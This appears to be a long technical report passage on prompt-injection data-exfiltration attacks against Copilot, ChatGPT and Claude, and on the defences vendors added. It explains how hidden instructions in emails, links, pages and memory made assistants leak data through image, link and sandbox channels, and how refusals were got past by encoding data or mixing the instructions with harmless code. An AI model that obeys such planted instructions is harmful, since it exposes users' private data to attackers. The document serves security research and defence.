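Varonis disclosed **CoSnitch** in August 2026. According to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot*, the researchers found it largely by talking to Copilot. Copilot's refusals included explanations, which the researchers used to shape their next questions. Eventually they learned how to write a link that ran a prompt as soon as someone clicked it. The link led to the same site as Reprompt's, which suggests that CoSnitch affected the consumer edition.

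CoSnitch's reach depended on which services the victim had connected to Copilot. Without any, an attacker could take only what the victim had shared in conversations with Copilot. If the victim had connected Gmail, Google Drive and a calendar, the prompt could make Copilot search for passwords in emails, files in Drive and appointments in the calendar.

One part of CoSnitch did begin with a document. When Copilot summarised a web page, it could store instructions from the page in its permanent memory of the user. The instructions would then affect later sessions, even if the user changed their password. Starting a new chat protected Marta when the assistant could not access her contract from there, but it would not protect a user from instructions already stored in Copilot's memory. Varonis reported CoSnitch in December 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers.

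### ReLeak: the email again

On 3 December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) reported three more zero-click chains in Microsoft 365 Copilot. They were found by the same team that had found EchoLeak, which now belonged to Cato Networks after Cato bought Aim Security in September 2025. The researchers used AI agents to write and test hostile prompts (Infosecurity Magazine, *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot*), a method that should also make such flaws easier for criminals to find.

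All three chains start as EchoLeak did, with an outsider's email that Copilot processes while helping the employee with something else. Microsoft's injection classifier failed again, eighteen months after EchoLeak became public. Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* gives the same general reason as before, which is that Copilot would not follow blunt commands but would follow instructions disguised as legitimate requests.

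The chains differ in how the data gets out.

- *Pictures.* Copilot puts the data in a picture's address, and Bing forwards the request to the attacker's server. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot*, names Teams as the relay, but both Infosecurity Magazine and Punto Informatico name Bing.
- *Generated files.* Copilot creates a document containing a link with the data in its address. After the file reaches OneDrive or SharePoint, Microsoft's background software visits the link. The researchers made this work with Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files.
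- *Code.* Copilot can write and run small programs in a sandbox. Microsoft's documentation said that the sandbox blocked outgoing network traffic, but the researchers got a program to send data directly to an outside server.

The researchers reported the ReLeak flaws between 29 July and 20 August 2026, within eleven weeks of the SearchLeak fix. If the picture chain did use Bing as its relay, a request could still travel through Bing to an attacker's server after that fix. That would be the clearest sign of how narrow the earlier repairs were. Microsoft may have closed only the route that Varonis used.

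The other two chains avoid the employee's browser, so a content security policy doesn't stop them. One uses a file that Microsoft's servers open later, possibly after the chat has ended, and the other uses a program running in Microsoft's sandbox. Each new Copilot capability needs its own restriction on outgoing requests. The chains worked independently, so fixing one left the other two available, though the researchers did not demonstrate all three in one attack.

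Microsoft fixed the code sandbox on 17 September, the generated files on 11 November and the pictures on 15 November. Given the range of reporting dates, the sandbox fix took between four and just over seven weeks, and the picture fix took between twelve and sixteen weeks.

| Chain | Entry point | Data in reach | Outbound channel | Edition | Reported | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Email that Copilot retrieves | Emails and files open to the employee | Picture, relayed by Teams | Microsoft 365 Copilot | January 2025 | May 2025 |
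| Reprompt | Clicked link | Personal details and recent files | Repeated requests to the attacker's server | Copilot Personal | 31 August 2025 | 13 January 2026 |
| SearchLeak | Clicked link | Email, calendar, OneDrive and SharePoint | Picture, relayed by Bing | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Before June 2026 | June 2026 |
| CoSnitch | Clicked link; also a web page, for the memory flaw | Conversations, plus connected email, files and calendar | Transfer to the attacker's server | Apparently consumer Copilot | December 2025 | By August 2026 |
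| ReLeak | Email that Copilot processes | Emails and files open to the employee | Picture, generated file or code | Microsoft 365 Copilot | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 17 September to 15 November 2026 |

### Severity scores and evidence of misuse

Sources disagree about how serious SearchLeak was. TechRadar reports that Microsoft rated it 10 out of 10. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) reports that Microsoft marked it "critical" but scored it 6.5, while the US government's National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. TechRadar's figure probably comes from misreading the "critical" label as a score of 10.

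Microsoft's score is 6.5 rather than 7.5 because the victim has to click, according to Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* (2026). Under version 3.1 of the standard scoring formula, a flaw that an outsider can easily exploit over the internet, and that exposes data without altering or destroying any, scores 7.5 if the victim doesn't have to do anything and 6.5 if she does. The two organisations therefore seem to have agreed about the damage but not about whether the victim must click. CoSnitch scored 8.8 and the code chain in ReLeak 8.6. These scores don't measure how often an attack would succeed, and Reddy and Gujral give no success rate for EchoLeak.

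No confirmed victims are known. Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited EchoLeak. Harper found no reports from Varonis or Microsoft that Reprompt had been misused, and ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* found none for SearchLeak. TechRadar describes what the CoSnitch researchers did and what an attacker could do, but doesn't mention an actual theft. Cato knew of no customers affected by ReLeak, although TechRadar's headline used the word "campaign".

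This is only partly reassuring. A victim of EchoLeak would have seen an ordinary answer and had little reason to complain. With Reprompt, the original link did not reveal what the attacker later took. Microsoft is better placed to detect such attacks, because requests relayed by Teams or Bing pass through its own servers, but it did not say in its statement on EchoLeak how thoroughly it had searched or how far back its records went.

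The discoverers also have a commercial interest in their findings. Aim offered its clients protection against attacks like EchoLeak, Cato sells a range of AI security products, and Varonis is a security company too. That interest is a reason to discount words such as "weaponized" and claims to be first, but a weaker reason to doubt the flaws, which Microsoft acknowledged and repaired. It may also affect which products researchers examine. Two teams found all seven chains, and both had good reason to keep examining an assistant that their own customers use.

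## ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent: leaking data by choosing which link to open

In most of the Copilot leaks, the data left through the employee's own browser. In June 2025 the security company Radware told OpenAI about a flaw in ChatGPT that let an attacker take data from a user's mailbox without using the user's browser. Radware called it ShadowLeak. OpenAI responded with a stricter rule about web addresses. By September a Radware researcher had bypassed the rule with an attack named ZombieAgent, in which no web address contains private data.

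Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes an attack on Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode that spends five to 30 minutes reading websites and documents and then writes a report. Users could also let it read their Gmail.

1. The attacker sends an employee an email that looks like a routine message about a company reorganisation. It also contains instructions for the assistant, which the attacker can hide in tiny or white-on-white text.
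2. The employee asks Deep Research to go through the day's emails and report on a personnel matter.
3. The agent reads the attacker's email, along with a genuine one that contains a person's name and home address.
4. The agent encodes the name and home address, adds them to a web address on the attacker's server, and opens it. The server records the request.

As with EchoLeak, the attack only required the employee to use the assistant as usual. ChatGPT did not ask her permission, and nothing from the attacker appeared on her screen.

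Deep Research refused a plain instruction to send personal details to an outside server. It treated the attacker's address as suspicious and tried to search for it online instead of opening it. In some later attempts it opened the address but left out the details. The researchers succeeded once they had the model encode the details first, claiming that this would protect the data. They believe that the software making the request then received only a string of characters that looked harmless. This version worked every time in repeated tests, though Radware doesn't say how many it ran. Radware's *ShadowLeak* (2025), a shorter advisory under the same name, says a simpler version worked about half the time.

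### Out of the company's sight

Companies usually look for stolen data on their own computers, in their browsers and at their connection to the internet. ShadowLeak's request passed through none of these, because the mail went from Google to OpenAI and the stolen details went from OpenAI to the attacker. Only the employee's question and the finished report crossed the company's network. Radware points out that a company allowlist would not have helped. A content security policy would not have helped either, because it restricts only the browser. EchoLeak's picture request did come from the employee's browser, although it looked like ordinary Teams traffic.

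The attacker also had more choice about where to send the data. OpenAI already checked the addresses of pictures before the chat window loaded them, but Radware found no comparable limit on the addresses Deep Research could open, so the attacker didn't need a relay such as Teams or Bing.

The advisory warns that the company has no evidence to examine at its network boundary. The company would still have the attacker's email, unless someone had deleted it, but would need a reason to look for hidden text in it. Radware names no victims. OpenAI was better placed to search for them, as Microsoft was after EchoLeak.

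Radware calls ShadowLeak the first zero-click leak of this kind in ChatGPT. The "zero-click" qualifier matters because Rehberger's 2023 demonstration had already leaked an email summary from the WebPilot plug-in's server, where the user's network defences also could not detect it. But his victim had to open a hostile web page, while ShadowLeak's victim only had to receive an email.

OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August 2025 and acknowledged it on 3 September. Radware published its findings on 18 September. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* says that a check on outgoing addresses now also covers searches and page visits in Deep Research.

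### Addresses only as supplied

Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* describes the rule OpenAI introduced against such leaks. ChatGPT could open an address only exactly as supplied, even when told to add something to it. The reasoning is that an attacker has to write the address before seeing the data, so the address cannot contain the data. Under this rule, Marta's assistant could not add 640 to an address on the steel seller's server.

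But the seller could write a separate address for every likely price and have the assistant open the right one. ZombieAgent uses the same idea to spell out text. According to Radware's *ZombieAgent*, the attacker's email contains one fixed address for each letter and digit, and one for a space. When the user next asks ChatGPT to do something with her Gmail, the model reads the email, finds a private detail and opens the addresses that spell it. The attacker reads the detail from the server's log. ChatGPT has still followed the rule, because it has not altered any address.

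Inspecting the requests one at a time would not help either. Each contains only an address that the attacker wrote in advance, so a filter searching for names or passwords would find nothing. A user asked to approve one of these addresses would have even less chance of noticing the leak than Marta, who might have recognised her price limit.

Zvika Babo, the Radware researcher who found the method, reported it on 26 September 2025 through Bugcrowd, a company that handles such reports for OpenAI. Three days later he sent a version that he said worked every time, and Bugcrowd reproduced the attack the next day. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 16 December, and Radware published the method on 8 January 2026. Radware reports no victims and doesn't explain the fix. Later that month, OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) described a check that compares each exact address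 with an independent index of public pages.

### The same idea in 2024

*Exfiltration of personal information from ChatGPT via prompt injection* (Schwartzman, 2024) had already shown that ChatGPT could leak data by choosing which of several fixed addresses to open. At the time, ChatGPT was supposed to open an address only if it appeared in the prompt. Schwartzman hid an address for each age range in a long piece of code, with an instruction to open the one that matched the user's age. If the user pasted the code into ChatGPT, a single request revealed her age range. She did not have to state her age, because the model could infer it from a remark about finishing school that day.

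He then extracted a seven-digit postal code. ChatGPT would also open a shortened form of a listed address, so he supplied a different address for each position in the code and had ChatGPT shorten it to a length that indicated the digit. ChatGPT made mistakes when it worked out the lengths itself, so he had it run a small program instead. It opened at most ten addresses per prompt, so this method could extract at most ten characters at a time.

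A stricter check would have stopped the shortened addresses but not the age-range attack, which used every address exactly as written. Schwartzman had therefore published the principle behind ZombieAgent more than a year before Babo's report. OpenAI had classified Schwartzman's report as "non applicable". Babo went further by taking data from a connected mailbox without the user having to paste anything.

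Tenable's *HackedGPT* (2025) used a similar set of addresses, one for each letter, to get around different restrictions. It found that ChatGPT's picture check always accepted links to Bing, including the links in Bing's search results that redirect to other sites. An attacker can't alter those links, so the researchers got Bing to list one page for each letter and had ChatGPT display the links in the order that spelled out the data. OpenAI fixed some of the flaws Tenable found, but several could still be exploited in ChatGPT 5 when Tenable published its findings that November.

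Legit Security's *CamoLeak* describes an attack on GitHub Copilot Chat, an assistant for programmers. GitHub's software fetched outside pictures only if their addresses had a valid signature, which the model could not forge. The researcher therefore collected signed addresses for every letter of the alphabet beforehand. Reddy and Gujral had suggested signed addresses as a remedy for relays like EchoLeak's, but this fails if an attacker can obtain the signatures in advance. On 14 August, GitHub stopped Copilot Chat from displaying pictures, according to Petri's *GitHub Copilot Chat Hit by ‘CamoLeak’ Flaw Allowing Silent Data Exfiltration*.

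### How much a choice reveals

A *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If the model opens one of N equally likely addresses, the choice carries log₂ N bits. That is one bit for two addresses, about 3.3 for ten and about 10 for a thousand. If some addresses are more likely than others, the attacker learns less on average, because the choice is easier to guess.

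If the model chooses n times from the same N addresses, and the server can detect the order of the choices, the attacker can distinguish Nⁿ messages, which is n × log₂ N bits of information.

An attacker can leak the same data in fewer requests by using a longer list of addresses. A six-digit login code has 1,000,000 possible values, or about 19.9 bits of information. With ten addresses, one for each digit from 0 to 9, the model needs six requests to send the code. With a thousand addresses, one for each group of three digits from 000 to 999, it needs only two. Sending the whole code in a single request would take a million addresses, and at 30 characters each, the list would be 30 million characters long.

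All this assumes that the model picks the right addresses, and Schwartzman's trouble with the postal code suggests that complicated schemes may be less reliable than the calculation implies.

### If the order is lost

Requests don't always reach a server in the order the model made them. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* mentions this and caching as obstacles for attackers. A program that caches a page keeps a copy, so if the model opens the same address again, the server may not receive the second request.

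Suppose the server learns how many times the model opened each of the ten addresses, one per digit, but not in what order. For n requests and N addresses, there are (N + n − 1)! / (n! (N − 1)!) distinguishable results, the number of ways to choose n items from N when repeats are allowed and order doesn't matter. Six requests and ten addresses give 5,005 results, or about 12.3 bits. If the code has six different digits, the attacker knows all of them but not which of the 720 possible orders is right. On a login page that allows three guesses, the chance of success would be one in 240.

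Caching makes this worse for the attacker. About 85 per cent of six-digit codes contain a repeated digit, and the server would not receive the repeated requests. The attacker would learn only which digits occur in the code, and there are 847 possible sets of digits.

The attacker can solve both problems by supplying a separate set of addresses for each position in the code. One address means "the first digit is 4" and another means "the second digit is 4". The model opens one address from each set, in any order, and never needs to open the same one twice. Radware did this in ZombieAgent. This method requires n × N addresses instead of N.

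| Way of sending a six-digit code | Addresses supplied | Requests | Messages the server can distinguish |
|---|---|---|---|
| One address per digit, order known | 10 | 6 | 1,000,000 |
| One address per three digits, order known | 1,000 | 2 | 1,000,000 |
| One address per digit, order lost | 10 | 6 | 5,005 |
| One address per digit, order and repeats lost | 10 | Up to 6 | 847 |
| One address per digit and position | 60 | 6 | 1,000,000 |
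| One address per three digits and position | 2,000 | 2 | 1,000,000 |

The attacker can use a shorter list of addresses if the ones the model leaves unopened also carry information. With 20 addresses, each either opened or not, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations, enough for any six-digit code. But the model would have to convert the code into binary, and one missing request would change the code without the attacker noticing. If each digit position has its own set of addresses, a missing request leaves a visible gap.

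Rehberger proposes in Embrace The Red that an assistant should not visit the same address twice in one session. This would hamper an attacker who reuses a single alphabet of addresses, but it would not stop ZombieAgent, which uses numbered addresses, each of which the model has to open only once.

### Short secrets and long documents

Longer secrets take more requests to leak. Sending a 2,000-character page one character at a time takes 2,000 requests, or 200 prompts at the limit Schwartzman encountered of ten requests per prompt. To preserve the order of the characters as well, the attacker would need 72,000 addresses in the email, based on Radware's count of 36 letters and digits per position. Even with a thousand addresses and the most efficient encoding of those characters, the model would need more than a thousand requests, which would be slow and conspicuous.

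Leaking a login code takes only six requests, and the code may be more useful to the attacker than the page. Passwords, account numbers and dates of birth are also short. Secrets like these are the most exposed because the attacker can get all of them before anyone reacts.

Long documents are safer only if the attacker wants the full text. The steel seller doesn't need most of Marta's contract. If he expects her limit to be between 500 and 700 euros, he can write one address for each whole euro and learn the exact figure from a single request. With ten addresses, he can learn it to within about 20 euros, which may be enough to negotiate with. An attacker could also have the model summarise a document first. Rehberger suggests extending the vocabulary to thousands of addresses. If each stood for a common word, a 20-word summary like the one he took through ChatGPT in 2023 would need about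 20 requests.

Limiting the number of requests therefore reduces the leak but doesn't end it. Ten ordered choices among ten addresses still carry about 33 bits, more than a login code contains. To close the channel completely, the assistant would have to choose which pages to open without using the private data, for example by choosing them before it reads the user's mail. But then it couldn't find a supplier's name in an email and look up that supplier's website, which is the kind of task people use Deep Research for.

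### Lasting memory and spread to other users

Radware also claims that an attacker can keep taking data in later sessions. ChatGPT's memory, like Copilot's, carries over into new chats. OpenAI had blocked a chat from using memory once it had used a connected service such as Gmail, and had blocked ChatGPT from opening an attacker's addresses from memory.

Radware got around both defenses. The victim shares a hostile file with ChatGPT, and instructions in the file add two rules to its memory. One makes ChatGPT look for a particular email from the attacker whenever the user sends a message, and follow the instructions in it. The other makes ChatGPT save any sensitive information the user mentions. The web addresses stay in the email, so ChatGPT does not have to open any from memory. The attack also uses memory before Gmail, which OpenAI had not blocked; it had blocked only the reverse order.

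Radware says it demonstrated a leak of this kind that ran before ChatGPT answered each message, even in new chats. It also says it altered a stored medical history so that ChatGPT gave harmful advice. Tenable independently used ChatGPT 4o's memory to repeat a leak in every conversation, sending the data out through images in the user's browser.

Tenable's attack also got past a barrier similar to the sandboxes Iqbal and colleagues had proposed for plug-ins. ChatGPT had a separate model read web pages, and that model could not see the user's memories or conversation. But the model returned its answer to ChatGPT as text, and the researchers got it to include instructions that ChatGPT then followed.

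Demonstrations of recurring leaks of short details support the claim that one hostile file can expose whatever passwords, names or diagnoses the user mentions later, as long as the user keeps both memory and the mailbox connection switched on. They are weaker support for Radware's broader claim that an attacker could continuously take every conversation. Radware's report does not show a full conversation being leaked, and leaking one at one character per request would be slow.

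The evidence that ZombieAgent spreads is weaker. SecurityBrief's *'ZombieAgent' flaw exposes blind spots in ChatGPT AI* (2026) reports that the flaw allows "autonomous spread across organisations without user interaction". In Radware's account, ChatGPT collects email addresses from the victim's inbox and leaks them to the attacker's server, which then sends the hostile email to each address. ChatGPT sends no email itself, so the spread stops if the attacker's server goes offline or the recipients' mail systems block its messages.

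Each recipient must also have connected a mailbox to ChatGPT and then ask it to do something with that mailbox. Radware says it demonstrated the technique, but it doesn't report how many accounts the attack reached or whether it passed from a second victim to a third, so spread through a whole organisation is an inference from the method. Collecting addresses also takes many requests. Ten email addresses of 20 characters each, with a mark after each address, take 210. An attacker who already has a company's staff list could skip this step and send the email to everyone on it.

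## Rules on which addresses an assistant may open: OpenAI and Anthropic

ZombieAgent worked because OpenAI's rule at the time stopped ChatGPT from altering an address but did not restrict who could supply it. ChatGPT now opens an address automatically only if it is already public on the web. Anthropic's Claude opens only addresses from certain sources, such as the user's message or a web search. In both products, ordinary software applies the rule, so it still holds when a hostile page has misled the model.

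### OpenAI's index of public pages

OpenAI runs a crawler, a program that scans the public web and records the addresses it finds in an index. The crawler has no access to users' conversations or accounts. When ChatGPT is about to open a page or load a picture on its own, its software checks whether that exact address is in the index. OpenAI reasons that an address that exists independently of any conversation is much less likely to contain a user's private data.

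In Marta's case, the model added 640 to the picture's address during her session, so the crawler would normally not have seen that address. The software would then either tell the model to try another website or warn Marta that the link isn't verified and may include information from her conversation. She could still open the link, but it would no longer load without her knowledge.

Rehberger writes in Embrace The Red that, as he understands it, ChatGPT accepts addresses in the user's own messages as safe for the rest of the session. Warning Marta about a link she had just typed would be pointless. But people also paste text into their messages, and if ChatGPT does not distinguish pasted text from typed text, an attacker could get addresses approved by including them in a passage that the user pastes. Schwartzman's age-range attack in 2024 relied on pasted text in this way.

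In March 2026 OpenAI called this mechanism Safe Url and described it as a backstop for attacks that the model doesn't refuse. OpenAI said that training made the model refuse most of the attacks the company knew of, but gave no figures. Safe Url also covers page visits and bookmarks in Atlas, OpenAI's browser, and searches and page visits in Deep Research. Searches need the check because a query, like an address, can contain private data. Apps, and the small programs that ChatGPT writes in its Canvas workspace, run in a sandbox that detects unexpected communication and asks for the user's consent.

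Extending the check to more features matters because OpenAI's earlier check was missing from the iPhone and Mac apps. Rehberger warns that some OpenAI developers may still not know about the protection or may fail to use it.

The check makes ChatGPT somewhat less convenient to use. A page published this morning may not be in the index yet, and a document shared by private link should never be there. A page of search results for Marta's grade of steel and delivery date may also be missing. For pages like these, ChatGPT has to ask her or look elsewhere.

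### Why trusting whole websites is weaker

OpenAI rejected a simpler rule that would let ChatGPT open anything on a well-known website, for two reasons. Many legitimate sites have redirects, which forward visitors to another address, so a link to a trusted site can lead to the attacker's. A short list of trusted sites would also cause frequent warnings, and people who see too many warnings start to click through them without thinking. People could start to treat OpenAI's own warning the same way if the index misses many of the pages they want.

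OpenAI's earlier check trusted some whole domains. Imperva's *From ChatBot To SpyBot* found that it accepted any subdomain of Google's main domain (an extra name in front of the main one) and any address on OpenAI's own. Imperva pointed out that one unrestricted redirect on such a domain might defeat the check. Tenable later bypassed the check using Bing links that redirect.

In 2025, Rehberger found another way past the earlier check. Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection* shows that whoever wrote a web page or PDF could take details from the user's past chats, because ChatGPT had added those details to its context. He reports that changes OpenAI made around August 2025 stopped the attacks he had published.

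Requiring an address to exactly match one in the index removes the redirect problem for addresses composed during a session. A redirect link containing Marta's price limit would not be in the index, even if the address began with a reputable site's domain.

### An attacker who publishes the pages first

The check is weaker against someone who plans ahead. The steel seller could turn his list of addresses, one for each whole-euro price from 500 to 700, into real pages on his website. The 201 pages would look like a catalogue, and OpenAI's crawler might well record them all. If the instruction hidden in his article later made Marta's assistant open the page for 640, the address would match the index exactly.

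OpenAI knows about this weakness. According to Embrace The Red, OpenAI's accompanying paper, *Preventing URL-Based Data Exfiltration in Language-Model Agents*, discusses using a separate address for each letter. Rehberger adds that anyone with a fairly large blog probably already has 36 indexed pages, enough for the alphabet and ten digits. An attacker with such a blog only has to tell the model which page stands for which character.

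OpenAI therefore presents Safe Url only as a way to prevent the agent from quietly leaking a user's data "through the URL itself". The company does not promise to prevent leaks through the agent's choice of which public pages to open.

The check still makes the attack harder. In ZombieAgent, the attacker could invent addresses and email them the same day. Under the new rule, the attacker needs a website whose visitor log they can read, and the crawler must already have recorded enough of its pages. The attacker also has to choose the possible messages before the session starts.

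### Claude's fetch tool

Claude reads web pages with a tool that retrieves the text of a page or PDF. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, *Web fetch tool*, as of June 2026 Claude was not allowed to compose an address itself and could open one only if it had already appeared in the conversation, either in a user's message, in the output of a tool run by the developer, or in the results of an earlier search or fetch.

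The rule also excluded addresses produced by Claude's code sandbox. Otherwise, a hostile page could have made Claude run a short program that joined 640 to the seller's address. Claude could then have opened the result, because it would have "appeared in the conversation".

Anthropic did not present the rule as complete protection, and it advised developers to use the tool only in trusted environments or with non-sensitive data. Developers could also cap the number of fetches, which was unlimited by default, or restrict Claude to a list of domains.

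Willison tested the consumer version when the tool came out in September 2025. He reports in *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”* that Claude could not open addresses it had constructed itself, which he considered the most useful part of the rule. He also noticed a weakness in how many applications paste outside text into the user's message, because the tool then accepts any address in that text. Developers' own tools create the same problem. If one reads email, an attacker could email it a ZombieAgent-style list of addresses, and the rule as documented would permit every one.

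The two designs differ most in when an attacker can influence the check. To get past OpenAI's check, an attacker has to get pages into a public index before the session begins. Claude's software compared an address with the conversation, which an attacker can often add text to during the session.

### The gap that Ayush Paul reported

*The Memory Heist* (Paul, 2026) showed how to exploit this in the ordinary Claude assistant, without code execution or connected services. The private data came from Claude's memory. Claude summarises a user's recent conversations every day and adds the summary to each new conversation. It can also search the full history.

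Paul set up a website that showed Claude a false notice. The notice said that the site had to authenticate AI assistants and that Claude should identify its user by following links letter by letter. Each page contained further links, and the order in which Claude opened them spelled out Paul's name on his server. The same method revealed his employer and his home town, a common answer to security questions. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) explains that the site could recognise Claude by the label on its web requests. A person who opened the same page would have seen nothing unusual.

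Claude followed Anthropic's rule. Every address it opened came from a page it had already fetched, and the documentation had listed fetched pages as a permitted source since the tool's release. The rule prevented Claude from writing data into an address, but a stranger's page could still give Claude new addresses to choose from at every step.

Chained links also preserve the order of the letters, because Claude can't reach the links for the second letter until it has chosen the first. For a ten-letter name, the server has to produce only ten pages with 26 links each. OpenAI's index would have blocked this version, because the attacker would have had to publish every possible path in advance, which takes about 141 trillion pages for the final letter alone. But the attacker could instead publish 260 fixed pages, one for each letter in each position, and wait for the crawler to find them.

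Anthropic told Paul that it had already identified the problem internally and paid him no reward. Willison (2026) reports in *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets* that Anthropic then fixed the problem by stopping the fetch tool from opening links it finds inside fetched pages. Neither Willison nor Hackaday mentions any misuse or says whether Anthropic made the same change to the version it offers developers.

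The repair stops Claude from following links in the pages it reads, as people routinely do online. If Marta asks Claude to read a market report and check the statistics it links to, Claude has to find the statistics through a search, or Marta has to paste in the address. Attackers may still be able to use search results. In its attack on ChatGPT, Tenable got Bing to list one page for each letter, and a similar set of pages might work against Claude if an attacker could get Claude's search tool to return them.

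### A trusted operator and an unknown recipient

The fetch tool's rules do not cover programs that Claude writes and runs. These programs run in a separate sandbox that blocks most internet connections but allows some, including connections to Anthropic's service for developers. *Claudy Day* (Luz, 2026) describes how researchers at Oasis Security used that exception.

1. The victim clicks an advertisement in Google's search results that displays a genuine Claude web address. A flaw on that site forwards her to a link that opens a new chat with a prompt already filled in.
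2. The prompt looks harmless because the text box doesn't show the instructions hidden in it. She presses Enter.
3. Claude searches her past conversations for sensitive material and saves what it finds in a file.
4. A program in the sandbox uploads the file to Anthropic. It uses an access key that belongs to the attacker, so the file arrives in the attacker's Anthropic account.

One remedy for the Copilot links was to wait for the user to press "send". Claude did wait, but the victim could not see everything she was sending.

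The upload in the fourth step would probably pass a check on its address, because the address of Anthropic's upload service is the same for every customer and contains nothing private. The private data is in the file, and the key determines who receives it.

Anthropic runs the server, so it is the *operator*. The *recipient* is whoever can read the data once it arrives. An allowlist of domains shows only that the operator is acceptable. That is enough if the operator is the only recipient, but anyone can open an account with Anthropic, so an attacker can be a recipient too. Teams and Bing had to relay the data to an outside server in the Copilot attacks, whereas in Claudy Day the data could stay with Anthropic until the attacker logged in to collect it.

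The email program Superhuman had the same problem. It allowed pictures from a Google domain that also hosts Google Forms, and a form can store data contained in a picture request. Willison describes how a hostile email made Superhuman's assistant submit the contents of dozens of other emails to the attacker's form. Although it was reasonable to trust Google, allowing its domain also let data reach form owners who should not have been trusted. Superhuman fixed the flaw.

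Rehberger had reported the route through Anthropic's service in October 2025. In Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*, the attack begins when a user asks Claude to summarise a hostile document and ends with the user's last conversation uploaded to the attacker's account. Claude often refused, especially when the attacker's API key was visible, until Rehberger mixed the instructions with harmless code. Each upload could hold up to 30 megabytes, far more than an attacker could send through links.

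Anthropic closed his report as out of scope within an hour, then acknowledged five days later that this was a mistake. It had already warned of such leaks in its documentation and advised users to watch Claude and stop it if it accessed data unexpectedly. Few people could do that reliably, and someone who sees the upload has little time to react.

In January 2026, the security company PromptArmor used the same route against Claude Cowork, another Anthropic assistant. Oasis published Claudy Day in March, after Anthropic had fixed the hidden-prompt flaw. TechRadar's *Three high-risk AI vulnerabilities discovered in Claude.ai* reported that work on the upload route and the redirect was under way, and Oasis still described both as "being addressed" when it updated its account on 27 May. Oasis, which sells software for controlling AI agents, reports no victims.

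Rehberger proposes letting the sandbox communicate only with the logged-in user's account. This would check which account receives the data as well as who operates the service, and it would inconvenience few users, since few need Claude's sandbox to reach someone else's Anthropic account. But Anthropic can do this easily only for its own service. The sandbox's default list also includes GitHub and services that distribute software packages, and Rehberger thinks some of these may permit similar leaks.

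### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI offers a stricter optional setting, Lockdown Mode, for people willing to give up more features. The company announced it for business, education and healthcare customers in *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (February 2026) and extended it to personal accounts in June. OpenAI says most users do not need it.

In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT reads only saved copies of web pages, so browsing sends no live request outside OpenAI's network. This prevents the leak that Safe Url allows. Even if all 201 of the seller's price pages are in the index, his server receives nothing when Marta's assistant opens a saved copy of one, so he does not learn which page it chose.

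The setting greatly limits what ChatGPT can do. According to OpenAI's help page, *Lockdown Mode*, search results may be out of date or missing. Deep Research and agent mode, in which ChatGPT carries out tasks on websites, do not work. ChatGPT may not show pictures in its ordinary answers, and it cannot download files to analyse. Marta could still upload her contract and ask about its clauses, but she could not rely on ChatGPT for today's steel price.

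Connected apps are harder to restrict without making them useless. On personal accounts, Lockdown Mode stops apps from accessing outside services live, or making changes there, when doing so conflicts with its protections. In larger organisations, administrators decide which apps and actions remain available. OpenAI advises them not to enable actions that write data, even in a trusted app, unless they can confirm that an attacker could not see the result. This advice distinguishes an app's operator from the recipient of its data, since an app from a reputable company can still post a note where a stranger can read it.

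OpenAI does not claim that Lockdown Mode prevents every leak. Hostile instructions in a saved page or an uploaded file can still reach the model and distort its answer, and data may still leak through enabled apps. The setting also does not affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant.

Users can turn Lockdown Mode off for a single chat. Marta might discuss the contract with it on, then turn it off in a new chat to research the steel market. But Lockdown Mode does not change ChatGPT's memory. If ChatGPT has remembered her price limit from the protected chat, the figure may be available in the unprotected one, where a stranger can again try to extract it through a web page.

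## Apps sharing one conversation in ChatGPT

Checking web addresses does little when the data goes to an app the user has connected, because people connect apps in order to send them data. In October 2025, eighteen months after closing its plug-in platform, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Apps, which again put several companies' software into one conversation. *Confused ChatGPT* (Wang, Jha and Lin, 2026) examines what one of these apps can do to another.

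OpenAI opened a store for the apps in December 2025. Wang and colleagues counted 122 apps that month and 888 on 4 May 2026, including 32 of OpenAI's own, such as its connections to Gmail and Slack. Each outside app runs on its developer's server and offers the model *tools*, which are functions the model can call, such as a flight search. A user connects an app once and can then use it in any chat. The model may also call the app without being asked if the conversation seems to need it. As with plug-ins, all the apps in a conversation share one context.

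OpenAI lets apps share one conversation because the product is meant to combine them. A user can ask a flight app for a flight to Tokyo next Friday and then say "add the departure to my calendar". The model takes the time from the flight app's result and passes it to the calendar app, even though the two developers may never have heard of each other. It can also compare prices in a hotel app with the points in a rewards app. If each app had its own conversation, the user would have to copy the details between them.

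An app can also display a panel in the chat, such as a map or a quiz. The browser's same-origin policy keeps the panel's code separate from ChatGPT's own page. But OpenAI provides a function that lets the panel post a message to the model, which then responds. One language-learning app uses it after each quiz to ask the model for a practice sentence. Of the 888 apps, 75 used this function. The message enters the context that the apps share, where the same-origin policy does not separate one app's text from another's.

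### Acting through another app

Wang and colleagues call their attack *cross-app context poisoning*. A hostile app puts an instruction about some other app into the shared context, and the model follows the instruction when it calls that other app. This is a form of indirect prompt injection, which the researchers distinguish by three properties:

- The instruction persists across turns, so it can take effect long after the user has finished with the hostile app.
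- The effect appears in a different app's output. A user who gets bad results will probably blame that app, or assume that the model made a mistake.
- The hostile app delivers the instruction through functions that ChatGPT gives to every connected app, so the attacker doesn't have to break into anything.

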